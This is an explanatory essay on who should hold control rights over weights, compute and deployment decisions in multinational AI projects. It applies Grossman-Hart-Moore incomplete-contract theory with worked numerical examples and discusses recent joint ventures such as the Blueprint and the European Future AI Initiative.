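# Who should control a jointly built AI: property-rights theory applied to weights, compute and deployment decisions

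## Joint AI projects and the decisions an agreement leaves open

In a joint AI project, several states or firms pay for, build and use one artificial intelligence system together. Governments are interested in such projects because the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, cost more to develop than most countries can spend alone. The partners begin with an agreement, which usually sets out what each contributes, who gets access and how they divide any income. It cannot cover every decision, because the partners will keep discovering what the system can do long after they sign.

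The gaps matter most to a member that gave something up to join. Suppose a mid-sized country runs its own AI programme, with a research team, a data centre and a model some way behind the best. It closes the programme and sends its money and researchers to a common project in return for promised access to the common model. Four years later the model turns out to have an ability that nobody discussed during the negotiations, and the partners disagree about whether to use it. By then the country has lost its independent capability, its ability to build and run frontier AI without the other members. If the decision goes against it, it cannot leave and resume its own programme as before. So it has good reason to ask, before signing, who will make the decisions that the agreement leaves open.

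In work from 1986 and 1990, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore defined ownership of an asset as the power to make the decisions a contract leaves open. Their formal model shows how that power affects later bargaining. Applying the theory to AI requires some idea of what there is to own.

### Weights, compute and deployment decisions

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights, which are useless at the start of training. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from what the developers want, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, repeating this many times. Anyone with the trained weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it is easy to move on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original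 intact.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train a model and then run it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Training takes one huge, concentrated effort, and its cost does not depend on how many people later use the model. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, and countries can divide that work among themselves. Nobody can copy a data centre as they would copy a file. It is in a particular country, uses that country's electricity and falls under its law.

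Deployment decisions are choices about who may use the model, for what, and with which goals and limits built in. They include whether a member's army may plan operations with it, whether foreign companies get access and at what price, and whether the model should refuse to look for flaws in other people's software. Some of these choices become rules for users. Developers can build others into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, which gives the people who do the last round of training a good deal of say over what every member receives.

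### What a contract leaves over

Two neighbouring farmers share a combine harvester that the first farmer owns. The second sold her own machine when they began sharing, and she pays a third of the running costs in return for using the harvester for ten days each August to cut her wheat. After a few years she wants to plant sunflowers, which need a different cutting head and ripen later. The farmers' agreement does not cover sunflowers. It is an incomplete contract, meaning one that does not settle what happens in every circumstance. The first farmer decides whether the harvester may cut sunflowers, because he owns it. He holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide how to use an asset in every matter the contract does not settle.

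Cash-flow rights are claims on the income an asset earns, and a party can hold them without any control over the asset. If the first farmer rents the harvester out in September and the contract gives his neighbour a third of the rent, she has a cash-flow right but still no say about sunflowers. The everyday phrase "a one-third stake" blurs the difference between income and control. That confusion could be serious in an AI partnership, where a state might collect 30% of the licence fees but have no vote on whether its own hospitals may use the model.

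The second farmer has also sold her old machine, so the owner can agree to the sunflowers on condition that she pays half the running costs from now on, for the wheat as well. She would have refused this in the year they started. Now she may have to accept, even though he has broken no clause of the contract. This is called hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence, once it exists, to demand better terms than the two sides first agreed. Hold-up can do damage even if nobody ever makes the demand, because a farmer who fears it may wastefully keep her old harvester or stay out of the arrangement altogether.

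For a jointly built AI, a good counterpart to the sunflowers is whether members may use the model to train its successor. A capable model can write training examples, grade a newer model's answers and program parts of the next training run. Suppose the agreement grants each member "use of the model for public services and industry". One government reads this as allowing members to build a better model. Another thinks it reckless to hand AI development over to an AI, and says nobody had this in mind. The text supports either reading, so whoever controls the weights and the chips can go ahead or refuse.

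An agreement may also leave open who has rights to the successor model. If members have rights only to the first model, they may soon hold secure rights to something obsolete. A member that kept its own laboratory could try to build a replacement, but one that closed its programme would have to negotiate for admission again, with much less to offer than the first time.

### Why AI agreements are especially incomplete

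All contracts have gaps, but partners building an airliner or a satellite know what it is for and can describe in advance most of what it will do. Developers of a general-purpose AI model find out much of what it can do by testing it after training. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, who estimate that frontier AI took roughly three years to go from struggling with basic tasks to nearing the limits of current tests. Even the best treaty drafters, working at the start of that period, would have written rules for a system that struggled with basic tasks.

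Dangers are harder still to write into a contract. The obvious clause would require the members to restrict the model if it becomes dangerous, but somebody must establish that it has. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of Anthropic, which put its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards as a precaution. The model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters had grown to the point where the company could no longer clearly rule out the risks. If the people who trained a model cannot tell whether it is dangerous, a treaty partner or an arbitrator is unlikely to do better.

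New capabilities also change what the members want. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a scenario of fast progress in which companies build models with far greater cyber and military abilities than today's, and national security agencies push to limit who gets them. The scenario is about the United States, but the agencies of a country hosting a joint project would probably respond the same way. A host that was happy to share a model as a research assistant may be reluctant to share it once the same weights can also be used as a weapon.

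An agreement need not list every case, and can sensibly set up a council to decide whatever the text leaves open. The council then holds the residual control rights, and its voting rule determines which members get their way. The members also cannot rely much on the courts. A judge may fill a gap in a contract between two firms by reading in a reasonable term, but a sovereign state that has the data centre on its soil is much harder to compel.

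### The Blueprint and the projects since

The Blueprint is also a detailed case for building such a project. Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025, with twenty-nine authors and a lead drafter at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They write for what they call AI bridge powers, countries that have strengths in research, data and computing but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. They argue that a partnership of these countries can feasibly produce frontier models and is essential for their sovereignty, prosperity and security.

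The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. One argument is that countries with so little compute must either depend on foreign systems, which suppliers can restrict or withdraw, or go without and be weaker for it.

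Pooling is meant to offer a way out, and the case for it is strong for training. The cost of a training run is fixed, so ten countries that share one run save most of what ten separate runs would cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computing cluster it uses from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extrapolate past growth, and the memo warns about their reliability. The members would also pool talent and expensive data, such as examples labelled by experts. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

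That last figure includes anyone born elsewhere who now works for an American laboratory, so it counts people whom a partnership might recruit, many of whom would have to be persuaded to move. The compute estimate is also uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues think that existing and planned capacity will probably suffice for the next few years, but they add that keeping up will probably take much more investment, and they assume that American companies will keep selling the chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that middle powers together can preserve meaningful technological agency. The case for pooling looks stronger than the case that pooling will be enough to reach the frontier.

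The Blueprint deliberately leaves open who would own the resulting models. The founding members would decide whether to license them, have a central body run them and give members access, release them openly, or combine these options. For illustration, Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing. All members might share the licensing rights, or the rights might depend on each member's contribution, following the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Members would keep their existing intellectual property and share what they develop together, including trade secrets. The memo also lists Airbus and the satellite organisation Intelsat as precedents. A separate plan, "Intelsat for AGI", uses Intelsat as the model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence.

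Most of this concerns access and benefits. Residual control gets much less attention, though the options differ greatly in who would hold it. A licence leaves any use it does not mention to whoever grants it, while an open release leaves such uses to anyone with enough compute. In the OECD article, countries share the training and then deploy the model independently, which works only if each holds a copy of the weights or has a firm right to one.

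Abecassis and colleagues propose concentrating compute in a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states. They advise against relying on data centres in non-member countries, partly because a foreign host could cut off access. But a member without a core facility would face the same risk from the members that have one. They also suggest that a group with differing interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology entirely. That is plausible if withholding it requires the consent of several members, but a member that controls the weights and the chips could do so without the others' agreement.

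One benefit the Blueprint lists is that, with a common model available, members' own AI companies could concentrate on applications and stop duplicating the underlying models. This saves money, but a member that closes its own programme also loses its independent capability, and the Blueprint does not count that loss as a drawback.

Several governments have started joint ventures since, though on a smaller scale. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI cooperation and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In June the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, a restriction it later lifted. That same month, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won a competition to build an open-source model with more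 than 400 billion parameters (weights) covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Open release largely settles who may run that model, but not who can build the next one. Domyn describes the prize as up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year, after which the consortium will need to find more compute.

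In October, Canada joined the body that runs those shared supercomputers, which gives its researchers and businesses access to JUPITER in Germany, one of the world's most powerful machines (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026), from the same day, commits them to work together on AI infrastructure, including sovereign compute, data and models.

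Seven European countries launched the newest venture, the European Future AI Initiative, on 2 December 2026. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit laboratory that would pool more than a billion euros and 100 million hours of GPU time a year. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation.) The pooled time would keep about 11,400 chips busy around the clock, less than half of JUPITER's 24,000. What appears to be the same laboratory is a public-private venture due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Non-profit status restricts what the partners can do with any income but leaves open whether the governments or the companies decide what the laboratory trains next.

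A country can join any of these ventures and keep its own programme. Keeping that programme will become harder to justify if training costs rise as projected, and the agreements the government signs now will shape the country's position when the programme ends. Those agreements can assign residual control in one of three ways, which can differ for weights, compute and deployment decisions. Under sole ownership, one party holds all the residual control rights over an asset, as the first farmer does over the harvester. Under joint ownership, several parties share these rights and must decide unanimously or by vote. Under distributed ownership, each party holds its own part, copy or site.

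## The Grossman–Hart–Moore model of ownership and bargaining

The Grossman–Hart–Moore model can be used to compare sole, joint and distributed ownership by working out what each member would end up with under each. It was originally developed to explain why a company would buy another company when the two could sign a contract instead. The mathematics works just as well for states, although some of the assumptions suit states less well than firms.

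### Two dates and an asset

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, model a business relationship with two dates. At date 0 the parties sign a contract and settle who owns which assets. Soon afterwards each party makes investments, such as training staff or designing equipment around the partner's needs. At date 1 the parties learn their circumstances, decide how to use the assets and collect the benefits.

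The date 0 contract is incomplete because it leaves the date 1 decisions open and cannot cover the investments, which are too complicated to describe or consist of effort that no court could verify. At date 1, the parties can easily write a new contract, because it only has to cover the circumstances that actually arose. But by then they have already made their investments and cannot recover them.

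Suppose a book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants a second print run, which its contract with the printer does not mention. As with the harvester, the owner of the printing press decides whether the press is used. The second run will probably go ahead regardless of who owns the press, since both sides can profit from it, but the printer can charge more if it owns the press.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as a single power, the ability to exclude other people from an asset. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it, and the owner of an insurance company's client list decides who may see it. The client list is a helpful precedent for AI because, like a model's weights, it is information. The power to exclude also gives the owner some indirect influence over people. If a member's researchers can work only on the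 joint project's computers, they have good reason to stay on good terms with whoever can close their accounts.

### What the model assumes

In the model, each party can see at date 1 what the others have invested, but nobody could prove it in court. Bargaining at date 1 costs nothing and always leads to the use of the assets with the highest total value. The parties are risk-neutral and always have enough money to pay each other. So once the investments are made, ownership does not affect how the parties use the assets. It affects how they divide the proceeds, and the division they expect affects how much they invest.

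Hart and Moore call the assumption of costless bargaining "very strong", and it is stronger still for governments, which keep secrets from each other and may turn down a profitable deal for reasons of national security. Hart and Moore's rough defence is to suppose that any agreement, however profitable, has a small chance of falling through. The parties should then choose owners so that few agreements are needed, which Hart and Moore argue leads to much the same owners as the original model.

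The model also has an enforceable control structure, which is a rule about which parties, alone or in groups, control which assets. The parties agree on it at date 0, it still holds at date 1, and nobody can secretly sell an asset in between. Grossman and Hart exclude from the owner's rights any that a government or other party has taken by force. This exception hardly matters for two firms in a well-run country. But in a joint AI project, a treaty that names an owner other than the data centre's host gives that owner control only as far as the host is willing to respect it.

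The theory makes two more assumptions about investments. First, each investment makes the investor more productive but does not improve the asset itself, so other people cannot benefit from it without the investor. Second, an extra unit of investment is worth at least as much when the investor has more partners and assets to work with. The first assumption fits AI badly because so much of the work on an AI model ends up in its weights.

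Hart and Moore also rule out date 0 agreements to share costs or revenues. They think such agreements would achieve little anyway if a party can later threaten not to trade, or to supply something unsuitable. For example, a right to a model's licence fees is worth nothing if whoever controls the model refuses to license it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Hart explains why he came to doubt the theory's foundations. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had shown that fully rational parties could do without ownership by writing a kind of game into their contract. Suppose a power plant buys coal from a mine. The mine's manager announces her costs, and the plant can challenge the figure. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party and then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between her figure and the plant's. If she agrees, she must have exaggerated,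 and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant also pays a fine. Because she foresees these outcomes, she announces her true costs at the start. The contract can then reward her directly for keeping costs down, so ownership isn't needed to provide incentives.

Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the idea, Hart knew of no real contract that used it, and he concluded that people are not as rational as the model requires. This is a problem for the theory's explanation of why contracts have gaps, but less of a problem for anyone who can see that a particular contract has gaps and wants to know what follows from them. Two states that tried the Maskin–Tirole game would also need a third party able to collect a large fine from either of them.

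### How two members divide the gains

Grossman and Hart assume that the two parties split the gains from a date 1 agreement equally. Each gets its fallback, which is what it could obtain by itself if talks broke down, plus half of whatever the agreement adds:

*member's share = its fallback + ½ × (value of cooperation − both fallbacks)*

Suppose two members, A and B, build an AI together. If each had kept its own programme instead, A would have gained 50 and B 30. These are their stand-alone values. Cooperation is worth 100, which is 20 more than the two could have made separately. The figures are illustrative, and the units could be billions of euros.

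Both members close their own programmes when they join. If talks later break down and neither can use the joint assets, A can get 20 from what it has left and B only 5. Now suppose A alone owns the weights and the compute, and so also makes the deployment decisions. A can then shut B out and make 70 alone, while B's fallback is still 5. They would make a total of 75 apart and 100 together, so an agreement adds 25, which they split equally. A ends up with 70 + 12.5 = 82.5, and B with 5 + 12.5 = 17.5.

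| Illustrative figures | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone value | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Fallback without the joint assets | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Fallback if A owns everything | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Share after bargaining, if A owns everything | 82.5 | 17.5 | 100 |

B receives 12.5 less than it would have made by staying out, although the project succeeds and A has broken no promise. If B foresees this, it will refuse to join unless A compensates it at the start. A can afford to, since it gains 32.5 more than it would have made alone. Hart and Moore assume that the parties arrange such payments at date 0, so they look for the ownership structure that produces the largest total, regardless of who receives it.

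Talks never break down in the model, and A never has to run the AI without B. But the split depends on what each would receive if talks did break down. If B could raise its fallback from 5 to 15, it would receive 22.5 instead of 17.5 without ever using the fallback.

### More than two parties

With three or more parties, some of them may be able to do a deal that leaves the others out. To handle this, Hart and Moore use the Shapley value, a method of dividing gains that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine the parties entering a room one at a time, in random order. Each receives whatever its arrival adds to the value that the people in the room can produce with the assets they control. A party's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all the possible orders:

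*share of party i = sum of p(S) × [v(S) − v(S without i)]*

*p(S) = (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!*

The sum covers every group S that includes party i. The value the group can produce is v(S), the number of parties in it is s, and the total number of parties is n. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The weight p(S) is the probability that party i's arrival completes exactly that group.

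With two parties, this gives the same answer as the earlier rule. Half the time, A arrives first and can make 70. The other half, A arrives after B and raises the total from 5 to 100, adding 95. The average is 82.5.

Hart and Moore illustrate the method with a luxury yacht, a chef, a skipper and a customer they call the tycoon. At date 0 the chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100. At date 1 the resulting service is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. The chef cannot use the skill on any other yacht, and the skipper is easy to replace.

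Learning the cuisine is worthwhile, since it costs 100 and produces 240. But if the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs agreement from both the skipper and the tycoon. The 240 is produced only when all three take part, and the chef is the last to join in two of the six possible orders, so his share is a third of 240, or 80. That is less than the 100 he would have to spend, so he does not learn the cuisine, and the net gain of 140 is lost.

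If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because the two of them can hire another skipper. The chef now adds 240 whenever he arrives after the tycoon, which happens in half of the orders, so he gets 120. That covers his costs. He would also get 120 if he owned the yacht, because he would still need only the tycoon's agreement.

Now suppose the skipper can also invest 100 to learn the history of the local islands and plan a better route, which adds another 240 to the value of the service. If the chef owns the yacht, the chef invests but the skipper does not, because the skipper needs agreements with both the chef and the tycoon and expects only 80. If the skipper owns it, the skipper invests but the chef does not. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the skipper each expect 120, so both invest. The total after costs is then 280, compared with 140 under either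 of the other owners.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies this framework to AI by modelling an organisation with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager's return on an investment is the sum of a third of what the investment adds when all three work together, a sixth of what it adds when the manager works with only headquarters, and half of what it adds when the manager works without headquarters. The last weight is the largest because it covers two cases, a manager working alone and a manager joined only by the other manager. The investment adds the same amount in both cases because the two managers cannot form a group without headquarters.

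### Who should own the asset

Hart and Moore prove a series of propositions about which control structure produces the largest total. Proposition 1 is that under any control structure the parties never invest more than the efficient amount, and generally invest less. An investor pays the whole cost of an investment but usually has to share the benefit with the people whose agreement it needs. Suppose that in the illustrative example B can train engineers to run the joint cluster, which costs 6 and raises the value of cooperation by 10. The engineers' skill is useless without the cluster, and A cannot use it without B. B would get only 5 of the 10, so it does not train them, and the two members together miss a net gain of 4. A cannot solve this by promising to pay for the training, because no outsider could check whether B had done it properly.

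The second part of the proposition is that if a change in control gives every party a larger share of what its extra investment produces, all of them invest at least as much as before and total surplus does not fall. The increases do not offset each other because, in the model, one party's investment never makes another's less worthwhile.

According to Proposition 2, if only one party has an investment to make, that party should own all the assets. It can then use its investment with any partners, so it gains the most in bargaining from having invested. This doesn't weaken anyone else's incentive to invest, because no one else has an investment to make. Hart gives the example of a power plant deciding whether to build next to a coal mine. If the mine stays independent, its owner can later demand a high price for supplying cleaner coal, so the plant may prefer to locate halfway between several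 mines. If the plant buys the mine in advance, it can safely build next door.

The purchase has a drawback if the mine's manager also has something to contribute. As an employee, she needs permission to act on an idea for improving the mine, and her new boss can demand part of the gain in return, so she will put less effort into finding such ideas. When both sides invest, ownership should usually go to the side whose investment matters more, though sometimes each side should keep its own assets.

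Grossman and Hart check this reasoning against the American insurance industry. An insurance agent's service helps persuade customers to renew their policies, but whoever owns the client list has the right to sell to those customers if the agent and the company stop working together. The agent's work matters much more for renewals of car or home insurance than for life insurance, which people tend to keep for many years. So agents should own the list more often in car and home insurance. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in life insurance. The figures are from the 1970s and 1980s, and the two businesses differ in other ways, but the gap is large and in the predicted direction.

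These propositions concern investments that a contract cannot cover. Money is usually easy to put in a contract, so the model gives no reason to distribute control in proportion to what each member pays. If A supplied most of the funds and B's scientists did all the work that nobody could specify in advance, Proposition 2 would make B the owner. That fits poorly with the Blueprint's idea that licensing rights might depend on contributions, at least if contributions mean money. However, Hart and Moore leave out the problem of raising funds, and a government that provides most of the money will probably insist on control.

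Under Proposition 6, a party that is indispensable to an asset should own it, even if that party invests nothing. A party is indispensable to an asset if, without that party, the asset adds nothing to what anyone else gains from investing. The others have to reach an agreement with this party whoever the owner is, so a separate owner would only add another person to satisfy. This is why the tycoon should own the yacht when both the chef and the skipper can invest. If only the chef invests, it makes no difference whether the chef or the tycoon owns the yacht, so Propositions 2 and 6 are both satisfied.

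An indispensable party also keeps bargaining power even when someone else owns the assets it works with. Hart points out that the power plant's owner would gain little by buying the mine if only its current manager could run it, since she could demand a huge pay rise instead of a high price for coal. Similarly, a state that owned a data centre would have limited control over it if only another member's engineers could keep it running.

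Hart and Moore describe an exception to Proposition 6, in which the investor chooses what kind of skill to learn as well as how much to invest. If the indispensable party owns the asset, the investor has some reason to choose a skill that suits a deal with that party alone. If a third, less important party owns it, nothing can happen without all three, so the investor chooses the skill that is best for the whole group. Something similar could happen in an AI project if researchers from a small member chose topics that mainly interest the member that controls the computers.

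The other propositions also follow from how many agreements an investor needs. They include those on vetoes and majority votes (4 and 7), complementary assets (8) and dispensable parties that invest nothing (9).

### How much a member keeps of what it adds

With two members, a short formula gives the share of an investment's benefit that the investor keeps. The rule for dividing the gains can be rearranged as follows:

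*member's share = ½ × (value of cooperation + its own fallback − its partner's fallback)*

Suppose a member does something that adds one unit to the value of cooperation. Let *b* be the part of that unit it could use alone, and *a* the part its partner could use without it. (The small letters have nothing to do with the names of the members.) The value of cooperation rises by 1, the member's own fallback by *b* and its partner's fallback by *a*. The member therefore keeps

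*½ (1 + b − a)*

of each unit it adds. In the illustrative example, A owns everything and B makes an improvement worth 10 to the project. How much B gains depends on who could use the improvement after a breakdown:

| B's improvement, worth 10 (illustrative) | b | a | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skill that is useless without the joint assets | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A skill of which B could use half at home | ½ | 0 | 7.5 |
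| A method of which A could use half without B | 0 | ½ | 2.5 |
| An improvement to the weights that A could use in full without B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows satisfy Hart and Moore's assumptions. They assume that an investment improves only the investor's own productivity, so *a* is zero and the investor keeps at least half the benefit. They also assume that an investment is worth no more to a party working alone than to the whole group, so *b* is at most 1 and the investor never keeps more than the full benefit. If a member owns everything and could use its improvement just as well alone, it keeps the full benefit.

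The last two rows show embodied investment, effort whose result stays in the asset and can be used without the person or state that supplied it. In the last row, the value of cooperation rises from 100 to 110, but the amount A can make alone also rises, from 70 to 80. An agreement still adds 25 and B still receives 17.5, so B loses whatever it spent on the improvement.

A member can also invest too much. Grossman and Hart allow for investments that are worth more outside the partnership than inside it, so in their version an owner may spend heavily to strengthen its position in the talks. Suppose A spends 4 on learning to do without B's specialists. The project is still worth 100, but A could now make 80 alone instead of 70. A's share rises from 82.5 to 87.5, a net gain of 1 after the spending. B loses 5, so the members together are 4 worse off.

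AI may itself change the values of *a* and *b*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that advanced AI turns a growing share of practical know-how, once held only in people's heads, into databases and model weights that an organisation can store and copy centrally. In their model, local managers should own the equipment they work with as long as their knowledge cannot be transferred. Once it can, the case for central ownership becomes much stronger, especially where parts of the organisation need close coordination. When a member like B transfers its knowledge, *a* rises. If B lets the project train a model on its engineers' working methods, the engineers may get more done, but A will also find it easier to manage without them.

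## What protection means for a member that gave up its own programme

Hart and Moore assume that an investment never lowers what the investor can produce, alone or in any group. Closing an AI programme breaks this assumption. In the illustrative example, member B could return to its own laboratory and make 30, its stand-alone value, before it closed its programme. Afterwards its fallback is 5.

Under the same rule for dividing the gains, closing its own programme lowers B's fallback by 25 and therefore its share by 12.5. B comes out ahead only if the researchers and money it releases add more than 25 to the joint project, although the two members together gain if these resources add anything at all. B does worse if its researchers also help A to manage alone.

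Closing also differs from the investments in the model because anyone, including a court, can easily check whether B's laboratory has shut, while no court can tell how hard B's engineers tried. The members can therefore agree by contract to pay B for closing, though they cannot easily reverse the closure once the researchers have taken other jobs and the chips are out of date.

### Four measures of protection

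A member can be safe in one respect and exposed in another, so four measures are worth keeping apart.

| Measure | B's position if A owns everything (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Share B can expect in a bargain | 17.5 out of 100 |
| What B has left if talks fail | 5 |
| What A can make without B | 70 |
| Result of joining, compared with B's stand-alone value | 17.5 − 30 = −12.5 |

Suppose one treaty raises B's fallback from 5 to 15, and another leaves it at 5 but reduces what A can make alone from 70 to 60. B's share is 22.5 under both. But if talks fail, B has 15 under the first treaty and 5 under the second. The model leaves out this difference because it assumes that talks always succeed.

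The model also assumes that A never replaces B. Hellmann and Thiele (2012), in *A Theory of the Firm based on Partner Displacement*, allow partners to leave for someone better, and find that one may leave even when it gains less than the other loses, if the other has too little money to persuade it to stay. Suppose a third country offers to take B's place, which would give A 85 instead of 82.5. A gains 2.5 by accepting, while B drops from 17.5 to 5. B would be willing to pay A 2.5 to keep its place, but it may be short of cash, and much of its 17.5 may consist of things it cannot hand over, such as better hospitals. If B could pay only 1, A would still gain by replacing it.

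### Paying B in advance

B needs at least 12.5 in advance to cover its shortfall, and A could pay up to 32.5, its gain from the project. A payment of 22.5 would leave each member 10 better off than it would have been alone.

The timing of the payment matters as much as the amount. If A promises yearly instalments, B has to rely on that promise after closing its programme, when A has less reason to pay. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) treats cooperation between states as two successive problems, first agreeing on terms and then making each side stick to them. Paying B in advance avoids the second problem, at least for the money.

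B could instead close its programme in stages and collect a payment for each. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models a similar problem in which two states repeatedly bargain over territory. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's odds of winning depend on how much territory it held in the previous round. If losing a little land means losing only a little strength, the states never fight, and one of them gives up territory gradually. But if a single concession would sharply reduce a state's strength, it may fight rather than concede anything, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the advantage. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as territory of this kind.

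Closing an AI programme probably also causes a sudden drop in capability, because a laboratory that has lost half its researchers and chips may be unable to train a competitive model. Even where gradual concessions are possible, they keep the peace in Fearon's model but may not protect the weaker side. If extra territory brings a large enough military advantage, the initially weaker state ends up with little or nothing.

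A may also be unable to pay. Hart and Moore assume that everyone has enough money, but A's government would have to find a large sum for another country before the joint model existed, while also paying for the data centres. If A paid 8 instead of 12.5, B would stay out, because it cannot join in part.

It is also hard to establish that B's programme was worth 30. Nobody can observe what it would have achieved, so B has a reason to exaggerate and A has a reason to be sceptical. If training costs rise over time as the Blueprint projects, B's stand-alone value might also drop to 15. B would then do better by joining for 17.5, even without a payment, but it would be just as dependent on A afterwards.

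A payment that looks fair in advance can also turn out to be too small. Suppose AI proves twice as valuable as expected and every figure in the example doubles. B's share is 35, but its own programme would have made 60, so the payment of 12.5 covers only half of its 25 shortfall. In the model this does not matter, because the parties are risk-neutral and can set the payment to be right on average. A government may care more about the bad cases, especially if they involve its security.

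### Why the theory may give B no control

If A can pay B in full, Hart and Moore would choose the ownership structure that produces the largest total value, and their Proposition 9 suggests that B should have no control. Under this proposition, a party should have no control rights if it has no investment to make and is dispensable, meaning that its presence doesn't change what the others gain from investing a little more when their assets stay the same.

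B can be valuable and still be dispensable in this sense. In the illustrative example, A makes 70 without B and the two make 100 together. If that difference of 30 stays the same however much A invests, B's presence does not affect A's incentive to invest.

Giving B control would then do harm. Suppose A can spend 6 on an improvement worth 10, which A could use equally well without B. If A owns everything, it keeps the full 10 and makes the improvement. If it needed B's permission to use the assets, it would keep only 5 and would not go ahead, so the members would lose a net gain of 4. (The proposition also requires that the parties can assign ownership by lottery. Without lotteries, a dispensable party's vote can sometimes help to balance the incentives of two investors.)

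This may exactly describe a member, such as B, that has closed its own programme. Its researchers now work for the joint laboratory, it has nothing of its own left to improve, and the project could continue without it. By closing its programme, B has increased its need for protection and weakened the theory's case for giving it any control. A member that still supplies something the others cannot replace, such as engineers who answer to its own government, is in a stronger position and may even have a claim to ownership under Proposition 6.

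B can reply that it will not join on these terms, and without B there is no joint total to maximise. If A can pay 12.5 or more, the reply changes little, since B takes the money and A owns everything. If A cannot pay enough, the members need the structure with the largest total among those that B would accept. With cooperation worth 100, B does at least as well as its stand-alone value of 30 if

*A's fallback − B's fallback ≤ 40 + 2 × advance payment*

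When A owns everything, the gap between the fallbacks is 65, which is why B needs 12.5. If A can pay only 5, the gap must be no more than 50, so the ownership structure has to reduce it by at least 15 by raising B's fallback, lowering A's, or both. This could be worth doing even if A then skipped its improvement, because the members would forgo 4 but keep the 20 they gain by working together.

B can make this argument only before it closes its programme. Afterwards, walking away leaves it with 5.

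### A rival bargaining rule

All these calculations assume that each member receives its fallback plus an equal share of the gains from agreement. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, and Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, question that assumption. Under the rule they consider, a party's fallback affects the split only if it is worth more than half of the whole. That party then receives exactly the value of its fallback, and the other receives the rest. Otherwise, each gets half.

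In the example, an equal split would give each member 50. A could make 70 by leaving, so it gets 70 and B gets 30. B's fallback of 5 doesn't affect the split, because nobody would believe a threat to leave for so little. B now gets its stand-alone value without any advance payment, but this is a coincidence of the figures. If A could make 75 by leaving, B would get 25.

What B should ask for depends on which rule applies. Raising its fallback from 5 to 15 is worth 5 to B under the original rule and nothing under the rival one. Reducing what A can make alone from 70 to 60 is worth 5 to B under the original rule and 10 under the rival one.

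The rival rule can also reverse the theory's predictions about who should own an asset. De Meza and Lockwood (2003), in *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, use the yacht example again. The skipper can spend 11 on studying charts, which raises the revenue of a cruise from 80 to 100. If he owns the yacht, he could earn 60 alone with the charts or 50 without them. Each amount is at least half the revenue, so he receives exactly that amount, and studying the charts gains him only 10, less than it costs. If the chef owns the yacht, she receives the 50 she could earn alone and he keeps the rest, which rises from 30 to 50 if he studies the charts. He therefore studies them only if the chef owns the yacht, whereas under the original rule he studies them only if he owns it himself.

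B is in the same position as the skipper without a yacht. Under the rival rule, it would keep the full benefit of training engineers whose skills A could not use without B. But de Meza and Lockwood show that this advantage shrinks when the investment improves the asset itself. If B improves the weights and A could use the improvement in full without B, A's fallback rises by the full value of the improvement and B keeps none of the gain under either rule.

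Which rule is more plausible depends on what the members can do during the talks. The original rule fits a fallback that a party has while negotiating, such as wages from an old job it keeps until a new partnership is agreed. The rival rule fits an alternative that ends the negotiations, such as signing up for a different voyage. If A owns the weights and the compute, it can probably run the model for itself while it negotiates with B over access. This suggests the original rule applies, so B would be unwise to count on 30.

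A treaty could try to change this by requiring A to keep the service running for both members until they settle a dispute. A could then get its 70 only by ending the partnership, which is closer to the rival rule. How much this helps depends on whether A obeys the clause.

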